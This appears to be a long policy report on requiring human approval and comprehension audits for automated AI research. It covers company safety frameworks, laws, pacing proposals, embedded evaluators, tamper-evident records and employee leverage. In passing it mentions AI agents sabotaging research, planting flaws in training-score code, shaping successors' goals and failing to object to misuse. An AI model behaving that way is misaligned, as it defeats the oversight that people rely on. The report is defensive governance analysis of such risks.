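A company that adopts audits may fall behind rivals that don't. Bodkin and colleagues answer that companies have their own reasons to want staff who understand the work, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have already accepted closer outside scrutiny. But neither company's promises to outside evaluators include testing what its staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest solution is a legal requirement that covers competing companies.

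The meetings themselves would hardly slow a company down. Researchers would spend more time keeping up all year with work that they now leave to agents, and the estimate of 150 staff hours doesn't include that time. If AI lets a team run 50 experiments a week but its members can properly understand only 10, a serious threat of failing an audit should push the team towards running 10. Audits therefore slow research in much the same way as human approval does, so a company that cares most about speed has the same reason to weaken both.

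No company has piloted comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial of at least 22 audits at a leading AI company. Failing an audit would not force the company to stop anything. Two auditors would grade each team separately before discussing it, with the goal of agreeing at least 90% of the time.

If the auditors found few gaps, staff might understand their work well, or the questions might be too easy. Bodkin and colleagues concede that they couldn't tell which from their pilot. The auditors could find out by also questioning some researchers about projects they had no part in, without knowing who had worked on what. If these outsiders passed nearly as often as the people who did the work, the exam would be measuring general expertise, and a pass would be weak evidence that someone understood what they had approved.

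## Company policies and laws that could require human approval

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework with thresholds for automated AI research. As of December 2026, none of the three promises that a person will approve every consequential action in that research, and the main US and EU laws don't require it either. The laws mostly require companies to assess risks and to document and disclose their findings, which a company can do while its agents keep working.

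### Company safety frameworks

AI can cross the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling means two years of progress in one. Because progress compounds, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing power and better algorithms together, a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain.

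Neither test measures how closely people supervise the research. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but the overall pace stayed level for other reasons. People could therefore check a much smaller share of the work without triggering the pace test.

Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which respondents doubted that anyone could draw an effective red line for automated research. One argued that more concrete red lines have less to do with the actual danger. An approval requirement has the advantage that it can apply from the start, so nobody has to spot when automation becomes dangerous.

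On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors that parts of its work may become difficult for any group of people "to understand and control".

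Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to require more human approval. It plans to monitor all critical AI development activity by logging it and having AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans security research, alignment tests and public progress reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's commitment at this threshold, whatever its competitors do, is to pursue goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes these as public goals and "not hard commitments".

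Anthropic does require human approval at a much higher level. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, must approve each Risk Report and decide whether the company's development and deployment plans can go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the report. But agents can do a lot of research between approvals, because Risk Reports appear only every three to six months. Even when Anthropic determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

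Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to describing approval steps, listing a review before internal deployment and reviews of pull requests among the company's safeguards. Under its policy, Anthropic must either keep the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or disclose noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. It could therefore give Claude, which already does some of the code review, more of it and tell the public months later.

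In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for stricter approval steps to guard against theft. The plans included mandatory code review for production code and required an employee's approval before anyone got temporary access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company could similarly require an employee's approval before an AI agent changes the code that trains the next model.

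Anthropic can also change its policy without anyone else's consent. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and version 3.4 was current on December 2. The most important change came in February 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to adequate safeguards whatever its rivals did, but the policy now commits it to delaying development only in limited circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, but employees and the public had no vote on it.

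OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher about as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, and OpenAI must then tighten security. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or new generations of models being developed five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

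This is a stronger promise than Anthropic makes on its own, but it could take effect late, since three months at five times the 2024 pace would already amount to 15 months of progress. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management then makes the decision, which the board can overrule. The company can loosen its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards.

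Critics object most to this self-assessment. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological risk, hacking and deliberate underperformance, but not for self-improvement. The July 2026 break-in raised similar doubts about OpenAI's threshold for hacking. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) that if the break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works.

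The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to requiring approval at a useful point. Its AI research thresholds cover AI that substantially speeds up AI progress and AI that could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost. Once a model reaches a threshold, a governance body inside the company must accept a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is manageable) before general release. For the AI research thresholds, Google extended these reviews to large-scale internal use. But Google chooses who sits on the body and can rewrite the framework.

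### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires human approval before people act on certain AI outputs, but this requirement doesn't cover AI development actions. Under Article 14, when a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Other high-risk systems must be designed so that people can understand them, resist automation bias, override their output and stop them. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article doesn't clearly specify how much the overseers must understand.

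Article 14 doesn't apply to automated AI research. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education and policing, but not agents that write training code. The Act also exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to requiring human approval. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act's rules for the most capable models. They agree to assess severe risks, including loss of control, and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the code and California law, and the framework devotes a section to this "risk acceptance determination". Under the code, someone at the company has to make a decision, but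 that decision is about a whole model, and the company is judging its own work.

| Rule | What companies must do | Whose approval they need | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Assess severe risks and send their framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office | Their own | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | Nobody's | $1 million per violation |
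| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Nobody's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 | Nobody's | None, since the Accord is voluntary |

SB 53 is the most useful of these for anyone who wants an approval requirement. It covers internal use as well as public release. A large developer's framework must explain how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it handles the risk that a model gets around human oversight. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so if a company wrote a human approval requirement into its framework, ignoring that requirement would be illegal.

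A company can still remove the human approval requirement if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A $1 million fine is also small compared with the cost of a delayed training run. And the requirement has to be in the document the company uses to comply with SB 53, which for Anthropic is a separate compliance framework, not its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, could lead to approval requirements sooner. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to a December deadline for hiring external auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, and could include approval steps for large training runs and first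 internal use. If the standards only require each company to have a process, an auditor could confirm that the process exists without learning much about whether it works. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar weakness in ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard under which Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates. It covers whether management processes exist, but not whether staff understand the work.

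### Proposals to limit the pace

Some proposals would slow AI research as a whole instead of checking individual actions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that companies must improve AI capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. One mechanism he proposes is the capability checkpoint, which would prevent a company from training or deploying a model past a certain level of capability until its safety and security had improved to match.

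Someone would have to judge when safety had improved enough, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees on this point. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power used to improve AI capabilities, an amount auditors can measure.

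*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Training could go ahead unless the government intervened, so this is a veto power rather than an approval requirement.

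Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Its pledge, reproduced in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" and restricts only research aimed at making models more capable, so safety research can start at once.

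Häggström finds 14 days so inadequate that he is "nearly" at a loss for words. He calls it optimistic to assume that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, but even then the waits would total only 12 weeks. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

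AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes much further, with a best guess that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would also delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or shape their successors to share their goals. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power, compared with 64% in their example of a company without limits. The freed computing power would go to customers and safety research.

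The AI Futures Project has estimated what several of these limits would achieve:

| Limit | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, for the same two milestones |
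| 15% cap from January 2027 | About a year until an "intelligence explosion" |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. The estimate for the longer waiting period also assumes it applies to every small improvement, which is more than Amodei proposed. Still, the 14-day trial looks by comparison like practice for a real limit. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, posted on the forum LessWrong, elifland and romeo (2026) rated caps about as good as delays or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay does more in the long run.

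The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wants limits that take effect only if automated research crosses thresholds for severe risk. The limits would then encourage companies to move resources towards applications or safety work. This approach would be less burdensome if the danger never appears, but it again raises the problem of recognising the threshold in time.

Days and computing hours are easier to measure than the quality of someone's judgement, but limiting the pace of development doesn't reveal flaws. If an agent has introduced a flaw into the code that scores models during training, the flaw will still be there when the waiting period ends. The period also ends whether or not anyone has reviewed the new model, so a company would do better to use that time for review and to keep the model away from capabilities research until a named person has approved it.

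### Evaluators inside the companies

Company policies and laws both need someone outside the company to check compliance. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

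Anthropic said in September that embedded evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements, but these evaluators don't approve training runs.

METR's review of Anthropic's August Risk Report illustrates why such access is useful. The public version stated that early indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. The public statement was true, but METR thought it understated the acceleration. Nobody outside Anthropic could have known how close the figure was to 2 without access to the private version.

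In the same review, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Zinner reports that the material redacted from METR's broader assessment included Anthropic's forecasts for future models. Days later, Anthropic relied on its expectations for future models when it decided that it had met its own threshold.

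Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold. It is unclear whether any current model triggers this requirement, because the November determination was about future models and the overall pace. Anthropic could close this gap by committing to a review of every Risk Report.

### Making an approval rule hold

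An evaluator checking approvals needs records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A company could give each approval record a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the record's contents and the previous record's fingerprint. If anyone altered an old record, every later fingerprint would change. The company would send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor each day so that the auditor could detect tampering.

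Fingerprints don't reveal actions that the company never recorded, so the auditor also needs records of computing use. Dean and Larsen propose a database that lists each computing job with its size, user, model and data. An auditor could use it to find every large training run and check whether each was approved before it started. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on the resources for AI research needs such records, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored computers to break the limit.

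Dean and Larsen think a basic version would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. This would be good enough for a cap on computing power but is less reassuring for an approval requirement, because 6% of a large company's computers could run many unapproved experiments.

| Question about an approval | What an evaluator inside the company could find out |
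|---|---|
| Did it come before the action? | Yes, by comparing approval and computing records |
| Would the system have stopped the action without it? | Yes, by attempting a harmless action without approval |
| What did the reviewer see, and for how long? | Yes, if the company recorded it |
| Would the reviewer have caught a dangerous request? | Only with planted test requests, which the company would have to allow |
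| Did the reviewer understand the work? | Only by questioning the reviewer without AI |
| Did a manager press the reviewer to agree? | Sometimes, through interviews and messages |
| Did the company avoid approval by using unrecorded computers? | Not reliably |

Today's evaluation standards often don't cover the people involved. Bodkin and colleagues note that AEF-1, a voluntary checklist for outside evaluators, doesn't require access to a company's code, development process or staff. A more demanding scheme proposed by Brundage and colleagues (2026) would give auditors months of access and the authority to interview employees about how processes work in practice. Auditors would need at least this much access and authority to check compliance with a human approval requirement.

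The public would see less than the evaluators, but companies could agree in advance not to redact the number of approvals, the time reviewers spend and the share of planted requests they catch. These figures reveal very little about how to build a better model.

Penalties also have to be severe enough to deter companies. Pausing the work that skipped approval would probably do this better than SB 53's fines, because the company would lose the time it had gained. Lawsuits could add to the pressure. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability for harm. Under that rule, a company that gave its reviewer five minutes to read an approval form could not use the signed form as a defence if the work caused harm.

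Congress could override a state law with a weaker federal one. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz agrees. Managers can also weaken a company's own rule without changing the published policy, by granting exceptions, shortening the list of consequential actions or giving each reviewer twice as many requests. Companies should therefore report every exception and every change to the list to evaluators before it takes effect. For large training runs and changes to the monitoring system, a law could also require a company to get an outside body's consent before dropping the approval step.

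## What employees could demand and how long their bargaining power lasts

AI companies can weaken their own approval rules unless someone they depend on objects. They currently depend on their researchers, but those researchers are building systems that may replace them, so the researchers might win an approval rule today that they couldn't win in two years.

### Why the bargaining power may run out

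Companies need researchers to make better models, so researchers can influence executives by credibly threatening to leave. Automated AI research reduces that need. Employees therefore have to win any protection before automation is complete, and the protection has to keep working after they lose their bargaining power.

Researchers have influence now. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, quotes an estimate that perhaps 100 people knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has grown, but so has the competition to hire them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers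 had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to stop resisting regulation, and the company has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. But executives had other reasons to change course, including a public backlash and several safety incidents.

Employees have done worse when they opposed something their company badly wanted. The journalist Garrison Lovely recounts in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Google let a Pentagon contract lapse in 2019 after its staff protested, and Palantir took it over. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. In 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse classified military work, and it signed a deal anyway. Lovely doesn't expect employees to be able to stop their companies from automating AI research, which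 is what the companies want most. An approval requirement is a smaller demand, since it lets automation continue with people checking the important steps.

As AI automates more of their work, researchers' bargaining power could keep rising until AI can also choose what to try next, and then fall very quickly. METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work mainly by helping researchers, and a researcher who gets several times as much done is a bigger loss when they leave. Employees who wait for their bargaining power to decline before making demands will probably be too late.

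A rough calculation shows how employees lose bargaining power as AI agents become able to do their work. Suppose a group of researchers threatens to leave unless the company adopts an approval requirement. Executives think there is a 20% chance that they mean it, and replacing them would delay research by nine months. The expected delay from refusing is therefore 1.8 months. If the requirement would delay research by one month, executives should accept it. Once AI agents can take over the group's work within a month, the expected delay from refusing falls to 0.2 months, and the threat no longer gives executives enough reason to accept.

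Human review will also take up a larger share of a project's time over the same period, as AI speeds up everything else. This gives executives more to gain from refusing the approval requirement at a time when employees have less leverage.

Safety researchers may have less power than these figures suggest, because their leaving doesn't necessarily slow down the next model. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep their top researchers. If that's right, much of the safety staff's influence comes from the people who train the models, and companies could easily ignore a demand those people hadn't signed.

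### Refusing and witnessing when AI does the work

Employees who object to a project can usually refuse to work on it, which gives them bargaining power while the project needs them. Once agents can do the work, an agent can replace anyone who refuses. An approval requirement applies to an action no matter who carries it out, so a person can still stop the action by refusing to approve it. This is the main way such a requirement could preserve employees' influence after their labour is no longer scarce.

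People who have to approve an action also get to see it. Suppose a chief executive wants the next model to secretly favour the company's interests when it advises governments. Today, many people would have to help prepare the data and train and test the model, and any of them could refuse or call a journalist. In a company of ten people and a million AI agents, the chief executive might only need to type an instruction. Requiring approval for changes to training data would give at least a few more people a chance to notice.

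A few approvers may not be enough to expose an improper instruction. If each person who saw it had a 5% chance of reporting it, two approvers would expose it about 10% of the time, while fifty witnesses would expose it 92% of the time. These figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues who have the same boss and own shares in the same company don't. Still, a company that wanted to preserve this check would need to rotate approvals among dozens of people. Otherwise, it could follow the approval rule and still avoid the check by having two loyal employees approve everything.

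Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows why employees have more influence when there are more of them. Coxon wrote publicly that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reports that two current employees, one of them Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, then confirmed some of what he had written. If Coxon had been one of three people left at the company, an executive could have dismissed him as a crank.

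AI systems could act as witnesses too, and they would be much more thorough than people. But whoever runs the company also instructs its agents, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that no one can count on agents to object without being told to.

Human witnesses need protection from retaliation. California's SB 53 gives some protection to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a serious danger to the authorities. Many engineers at AI companies don't fit that description, but making them formal approvers of risky actions would probably qualify them for this protection.

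### Whether the rule would outlast the people who won it

One objection is that a company able to replace its staff can also drop the approval requirement. DeepMind's history makes this a strong objection. According to Lovely, DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 even though Facebook had offered about twice as much money. In return, Google agreed that militaries would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence it built. The board met once, in 2015. The founders grew worried and tried to break away in 2017, but they stayed after Google raised pay and share awards for them and their staff. In early 2025, Google dropped the part of its AI policy that ruled out applications likely to cause harm.

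Few AI researchers will ever have more bargaining power than those founders had the day before the sale. They used it well and got the promise in writing, but the promise failed because nobody outside Google was in a position to insist on it after the sale.

A company could also keep the approval rule but choose approvers who always say yes. A contributor to the forum discussion *Unions for AI safety?* warned that if employees who care about safety get a reputation for slowing the company down, hiring teams will filter them out. After a few years, even approvers freely elected by the staff would be compliant. Outsiders couldn't easily tell, because a record of approvals looks the same whether the reviewer was careful, tired or obedient.

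These objections are strong against a promise that only employees can enforce, but weaker against a rule that outside evaluators or a regulator can also enforce. Because a law stays in force after the people who pushed for it leave, employees might do better to use some of their bargaining power to get companies to support legislation, as OpenAI's staff seem to have done in California.

The approval requirement could be worth having even if it eventually fails. Companies will probably have a period when AI agents do most of the research but executives still need some of their staff, and a mistake made then could carry over into every later model. If a company dropped the requirement during this period, the remaining staff would see it and could object.

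### What employees have asked for

The largest demand so far is *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement asking the US government to help build tools for pacing AI development. The copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatories as of July 28, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by August 2, when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it.

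Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count of early signatures against staff numbers taken from LinkedIn, which makes the percentages approximate:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff, to the nearest hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

Senior researchers signed the statement at a much higher rate than these shares suggest. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Schulman, who proposed the approval "leash" in 2023 and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines.

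Many people could sign the statement because it requires little. As Mowshowitz points out, it calls for preparing the means to slow down, not for slowing down now. It also requires nothing of the signatories' employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, but they would have been less likely to if it had required them to stop a training run when an engineer said no. Signing shows that an employee is worried, but it is poor evidence that they would confront their company.

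Google DeepMind's UK staff went further in May 2026 by voting to unionise, which Lovely calls a first for a frontier AI company. The organisers were mainly concerned about military work, including Google's work with the Israeli government and its expected deal with the Pentagon. They wanted Google to promise not to develop technology whose main purpose is to harm people, to set up an independent ethics body, and to let individual employees refuse work on moral grounds.

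An ethics body with the power to block projects could do much of what an approval requirement does, though DeepMind's first ethics body is a discouraging precedent. UK law gives the union little help in getting one. If Google doesn't recognise the union voluntarily, the union can apply for compulsory recognition, but that would oblige Google to negotiate only about pay, hours and holidays.

In an earlier letter, from June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies asked for four commitments. According to a summary on the website AI for Less Suffering, companies would stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. These commitments would protect someone who reports a dangerous training run, but would not let them stop it.

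Employees do not appear to have publicly demanded human approval of AI research actions. The idea has come from elsewhere, including Schulman's talk and the scientists' 2024 statement in Beijing. Employees may have held back partly because people are reluctant to risk their jobs for a poorly defined demand. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. Brookings suggested in 2025 that AI staff could insist on a seat on the board, a works council (an elected body that advises management) or technical procedures that prevent harm. An approval requirement would be one such procedure.

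### What a demand could contain

A demand could fit on one page. The numbers in this draft are guesses that employees and companies would need to test.

1. The company will not start a large training run, use a new model internally for the first time, or change how it monitors AI agents until two people have approved the action. The same applies to changes in the code and data that train or score models.
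2. Research staff elect one of the two approvers and management appoints the other. Both must know the field, and neither may have directed the work. At least 30 people take turns as approvers, however small the staff becomes. An AI system cannot be an approver.
3. Approvers get at least ten working days for a training run or a new model, and two for a change to code or data. If they haven't answered, the action does not go ahead.
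4. An approver may refuse without proving that the action is dangerous, but must give reasons in writing. If the two approvers disagree, a panel of outside experts decides within two weeks.
5. The company may not dismiss, demote or reassign anyone for an honest refusal, or reduce their pay or shares. Before dismissing an approver for any other reason, it must convince an independent arbitrator that the reason is genuine.
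6. Approvers may discuss anything they review with the company's outside evaluators, under confidentiality rules agreed in advance.
7. The evaluators compare approvals with computing records. If the company has skipped an approval, it stops the work, and employees who resign over the breach keep the shares they would have received in the next year.
8. The requirement ends only when an outside body finds that another method catches planted dangerous actions at least as well, and the staff vote to end it.

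The first clause is the hardest to comply with. If 30 approvers each spend two hours a day on review, and every change needs two people for half an hour each, they can review 60 changes a day. A company with agents rewriting its training code all night could easily exceed that. It would have to group changes into experiments and have people approve each experiment, or train more approvers. If executives would accept only part of the clause, employees should probably settle for requiring approval for training runs, first internal use and monitoring, which come up rarely.

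The panel in the fourth clause weakens the demand but makes it much easier to accept. Without it, one person could stop a company worth more than a trillion dollars indefinitely, and no chief executive would sign that. The panel's members would need access to the work, and the company shouldn't choose them alone.

The share clause in the demand is meant to make resignation affordable. It also gives someone who already wants to leave a reason to claim that the company broke the rule, so the evaluators should decide whether it did. If the staff has shrunk to 15 people whom the chief executive picked, the staff vote in the last clause would mean little, and only the outside body would offer real protection.

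### What US labour law allows

Most employees of the leading companies work in the United States, where few tech workers belong to a union. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) reports that AI is now giving some of them a reason to join one. If an AI company's staff formed a union, the law would support some clauses of the draft much more strongly than others.

US employers must bargain with a union about wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment, which lawyers call mandatory subjects. Most other lawful subjects, including business strategy, are permissive, which means the two sides can negotiate over them but the union may not strike or hold up a contract over them. When to start a training run looks like business strategy. Protection against dismissal after a refusal is a term of employment, and the number of reviews an engineer must complete in a day probably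 is too.

It is unclear whether a company would have to bargain with a union before replacing human reviewers with AI. In 1964 the Supreme Court held that the manufacturer Fibreboard should have bargained before handing its maintenance work to a contractor, and a union could argue that handing code review to AI agents is similar. But in 1981 the Court held that a cleaning company could close part of its business without bargaining over the decision, though it had to bargain over the effects on its employees. An AI company would surely argue that how it builds its models is at least as much a decision for management as closing part of a business.

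Employees therefore have a legal incentive to present a safety demand as a demand about jobs. Doing so would help them in bargaining but would hurt their case elsewhere, because critics could accuse them of using safety as an excuse to keep their jobs.

The law also doesn't protect supervisors, meaning anyone with authority to hire, fire, discipline or direct other employees using independent judgement, whatever their job title. This would exclude many team leads, including some of the people with the most influence. Directing 200 AI agents probably doesn't by itself make an engineer a supervisor, because agents aren't employees.

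Approvers could also lose the protection of labour law by being classed as managers. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that professors at Yeshiva University had so much say over academic policy that they counted as managers, and so had no legal right to bargain. A researcher who can stop a training run also has considerable say over company policy. Approvers could therefore lose their legal protection by winning the demand, which is a good reason to write protections into their employment contracts too.

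Strikers also risk losing their jobs. Since a 1938 Supreme Court decision, US employers have been able to permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions. Those strikers go on a list for rehiring when jobs open up. If they are striking because the employer broke labour law, the employer has to take them back. Permanent replacement isn't much of a threat to researchers whom nobody can replace, but it will be once an AI agent can take over their work immediately.

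A union contract may also come too late. Negotiating a first contract in the United States often takes more than a year. When he signed the July statement, OpenAI's Jason Wolfe wrote that many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. On that schedule, a union founded now might get its first contract around the time its members are no longer needed. First contracts commonly last about three years, and the employer can stop honouring permissive terms once the contract expires.

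Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer, largely disagreed with a pessimistic reading of this kind in a thread on X, and the person he was answering came to think that a union was possible. There is a good case for optimism. The law sets out what an employer must bargain over, but an employer may agree to much more, and a company that needs to keep its researchers has a reason to. Unions already negotiate many of the protections that approvers would need, such as requiring employers to show just cause for dismissals. Employees have some protection even without a union, since US law covers most private-sector workers who act together over their working conditions. A joint letter about having only five minutes to review each experiment would have a better claim to that protection than one about human extinction.

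### Research strikes and resignation pledges

DeepMind's UK organisers have considered "research strikes", in which staff would stop doing work that could significantly improve products such as Gemini but keep making minor updates to avoid detection. A research strike would hurt a company that depends on its researchers' ideas, and managers would struggle to prove that anyone was striking, since most research ideas fail anyway.

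A covert research strike, in which employees stay at work but do only part of their job, has serious legal weaknesses. US law generally doesn't protect this kind of partial strike, so a company could fire anyone it caught. UK law protects industrial action only if the union holds a ballot and notifies the employer, which is hard to do without being detected. Research strikes will also become less effective as AI agents take over more of the research, because the agents will carry on working.

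Resignation is simpler, but an employee can do it only once. After leaving, they have no vote, no access and no further threat to make. One person's departure rarely changes a company's plans, so some people have proposed pledges in which many employees promise to resign together if the company takes an action the pledge names. A trusted third party could collect the signatures and tell the company only how many there were. The pledge could also take effect only after, say, 200 people had signed, so that early signers would not be committed alone.

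It is hard for employees to choose a line that the company must not cross. They will disagree about whether it has crossed a vague one, such as "reckless development", while a precise one lets the company stop just short of it. An approval requirement would help, because whether a large training run started without two signatures is a question of fact. Employees could pledge to resign if the company skips an approval or punishes an approver for refusing. The company could still formally meet the requirement by appointing obedient approvers, which the pledge would not cover.

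OpenAI's staff have shown that a mass threat can work. In November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. But Microsoft had offered them all jobs, and their OpenAI shares were likely to be worth more with Altman in charge. Employees who threatened to leave over a skipped approval would instead be acting against their financial interests. The 2023 threat also helped the chief executive defeat a board that existed to keep him in check, so mass action by AI researchers may not strengthen oversight.

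Shares are probably the biggest obstacle. They vest gradually, and employees who leave lose any that have not yet vested. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He thought this made him more believable because he no longer gained from a higher valuation. Few colleagues who had stayed longer could leave while giving up so little, and Coxon still had shares in his previous employer, OpenAI.

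Researchers on work visas risk having to leave the country as well as losing money. After losing a job, someone on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Some nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the annual limit on these visas and could hire people who resign, but they would need real work and salaries for possibly dozens of people in the same week. A pledge that didn't account for these risks would mostly attract citizens and people who are already rich.

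### The OpenAI dismissals and the dissent that followed

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

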